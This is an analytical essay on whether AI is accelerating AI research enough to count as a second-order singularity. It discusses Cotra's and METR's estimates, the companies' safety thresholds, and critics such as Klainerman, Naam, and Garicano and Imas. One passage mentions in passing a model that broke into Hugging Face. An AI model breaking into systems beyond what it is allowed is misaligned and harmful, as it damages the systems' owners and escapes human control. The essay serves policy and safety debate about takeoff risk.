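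Cotra's own range for this step is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She uses tenfold to mean that each researcher works as if ten days passed for every day in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would probably achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

Her result depends heavily on the figure for overall progress. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included other companies' models, the same calculation gives 1.8 times for software and about 3.2 times for labour.

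Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to her estimate. This is weak support, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools are far better now, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

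### Do the gains compound?

One year of faster progress can't show whether the gains compound. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 20 in the past year. If it rises by 20 again next year, AI may have given research a single large boost. If it rises by 40, better AI is probably speeding up the research that produces still better AI.

Cotra's argument complicates this test, because AI's contribution could be growing even if the pace is steady. Ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so AI would have to help more each year just to keep the index rising by 20 points. This feedback might be real but too weak to cause an explosion.

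METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was. Even if there is no such bottleneck, the acceleration may not be compounding. Cotra's "naive extrapolation", which leads to superintelligence within a year, assumes that it will compound.

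### The companies' own thresholds

The leading companies' safety frameworks define levels of AI research automation that call for stronger precautions. These are some of the most practical definitions of something like a second-order singularity. Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026, and the versions of the other two frameworks in the table date from 2025.

| Company | Condition based on replacing people | Condition based on pace |
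|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Two years of progress in one, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase |
| OpenAI (highest level) | A superhuman AI research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

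In each framework, either condition is enough. The conditions about replacing people are closest to the usual, looser sense of a second-order singularity. The cost limits sensibly exclude a system that could do the research but would cost too much to use.

A company could meet the conditions about pace while people still made all the important decisions. It could also fully automate its research and fail to meet them, if new ideas were getting harder to find as fast as AI was getting better. The conditions also require very different speeds. If a new generation of models used to take five months, a company would meet Anthropic's condition by cutting that to two and a half months, and OpenAI's by cutting it to one.

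*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a further requirement in Anthropic's policy, that continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. This makes Anthropic's condition the only one in the table that deals directly with compounding.

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show how hard such thresholds are to apply. In August it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document expressed less certainty and gave a central estimate just below two. From its figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant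 researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers.

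Anthropic's policy sensibly allows the company to rely on expectations. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof may take precautions too late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic doesn't state in the filing how much acceleration it expects or when.

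Anthropic expects progress to be twice as fast, largely because of AI, while people continue to direct the research. The company is therefore not claiming in its announcement that a second-order singularity has occurred.

### Who says the singularity has begun?

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's statement in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity" and Sam Altman's statement four months later that "the takeoff has started". "Takeoff" suggests a process, but when Altman said in July 2026 that we were now in the singularity, he didn't make clear whether he meant that AI had reached a certain level or had begun to improve itself.

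Riemer and Peter reject both claims in their reply for the University of Sydney. They deny a first-order singularity because they don't think human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale. They deny a second-order one because, they argue, a model's weights are fixed after training. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and making it smarter would have required a new training run on data that people had selected.

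The fixed weights matter less than Riemer and Peter suggest, because a second-order singularity requires AI to build better successors, which a model could do without changing itself. Their stronger argument is that people still start and direct the process to which AI contributes. OpenAI's figures on planning and human intervention support this, although the amount of intervention is falling.

Klainerman, a mathematician, similarly distinguishes improving components under human direction from a process that sustains itself. He compares AI research with attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have made many parts of a cell, but getting them to work together is much harder, because a reaction that succeeds alone may fail when other compounds are present.

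The comparison explains well why automating many separate research tasks might not automate research as a whole, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Chemists have to assemble a working system from separate parts, whereas AI research already works, with people doing some of the steps. AI companies can automate those steps one at a time and check whether the whole process still works.

Klainerman also doubts that optimisation towards goals set by people can produce new conceptual frameworks, such as calculus or the theory of evolution. He may be right, but AI might not need such frameworks to improve itself, since much of the recent progress in algorithms has come from many small changes.

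### The case against an explosion

The writer Ramez Naam argued in September that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises his reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of research, better AI would bring diminishing returns, faster progress would require exponentially more computing power and money, and there was no sign of acceleration.

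METR's findings have since weakened the last of these. OpenAI's November figures partly support the first. Without help, agents still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks, but their success rate on these tasks nearly tripled in seven months. As with Thorstad's objection, diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of progress now costs more. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Rising costs are a serious problem for a company that has to pay for the next round of research, even if its newest AI is better than the previous one.

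The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years. He argues that in both fields AI can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. His argument fits small experiments, where a computer can measure the result in hours. It applies less well to judging whether a method will still work in a training run that takes months, or deciding which abilities are worth measuring.

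These claims and replies concern different things:

| Who | Order | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Second | Takeoff has started |
| Altman, July 2026 | Unclear | We are in the singularity |
| Riemer and Peter | Both | Neither has happened |
| Klainerman | Mostly second | AI does not sustain its own improvement |
| Naam | Second | An explosion is not imminent |
| Garicano and Imas | Second | An explosion is less likely because ideas are getting harder to find |
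| Patel | Second | Progress will become radically faster once AI matches the best researchers |
| Cotra | Second | AI is already speeding up research dramatically, and this could compound |

Several of these positions are compatible. Cotra could be right that AI has greatly sped up research at one company, Klainerman that the process still depends on people, and Garicano and Imas that rising costs will prevent an intelligence explosion.

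### Is an explosion the right thing to worry about?

Smith doubts that debates about AI safety should focus on an intelligence explosion. There is a good case for this, since many dangers don't depend on how an AI system came about. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous whether people or AI designed the model. But the speed of progress affects how much time people have to prepare. If progress doubles in speed, a law that takes eighteen months to come into force will first apply to systems that would otherwise have been three years away.

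Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which fits both METR's and OpenAI's results. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient to AI's risks.

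Their view is compatible with METR's finding, which is about the pace of research inside one company. It is most convincing for benefits that depend on organisations changing how they work, and less so for some harms, since a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for the hospital to adopt AI.
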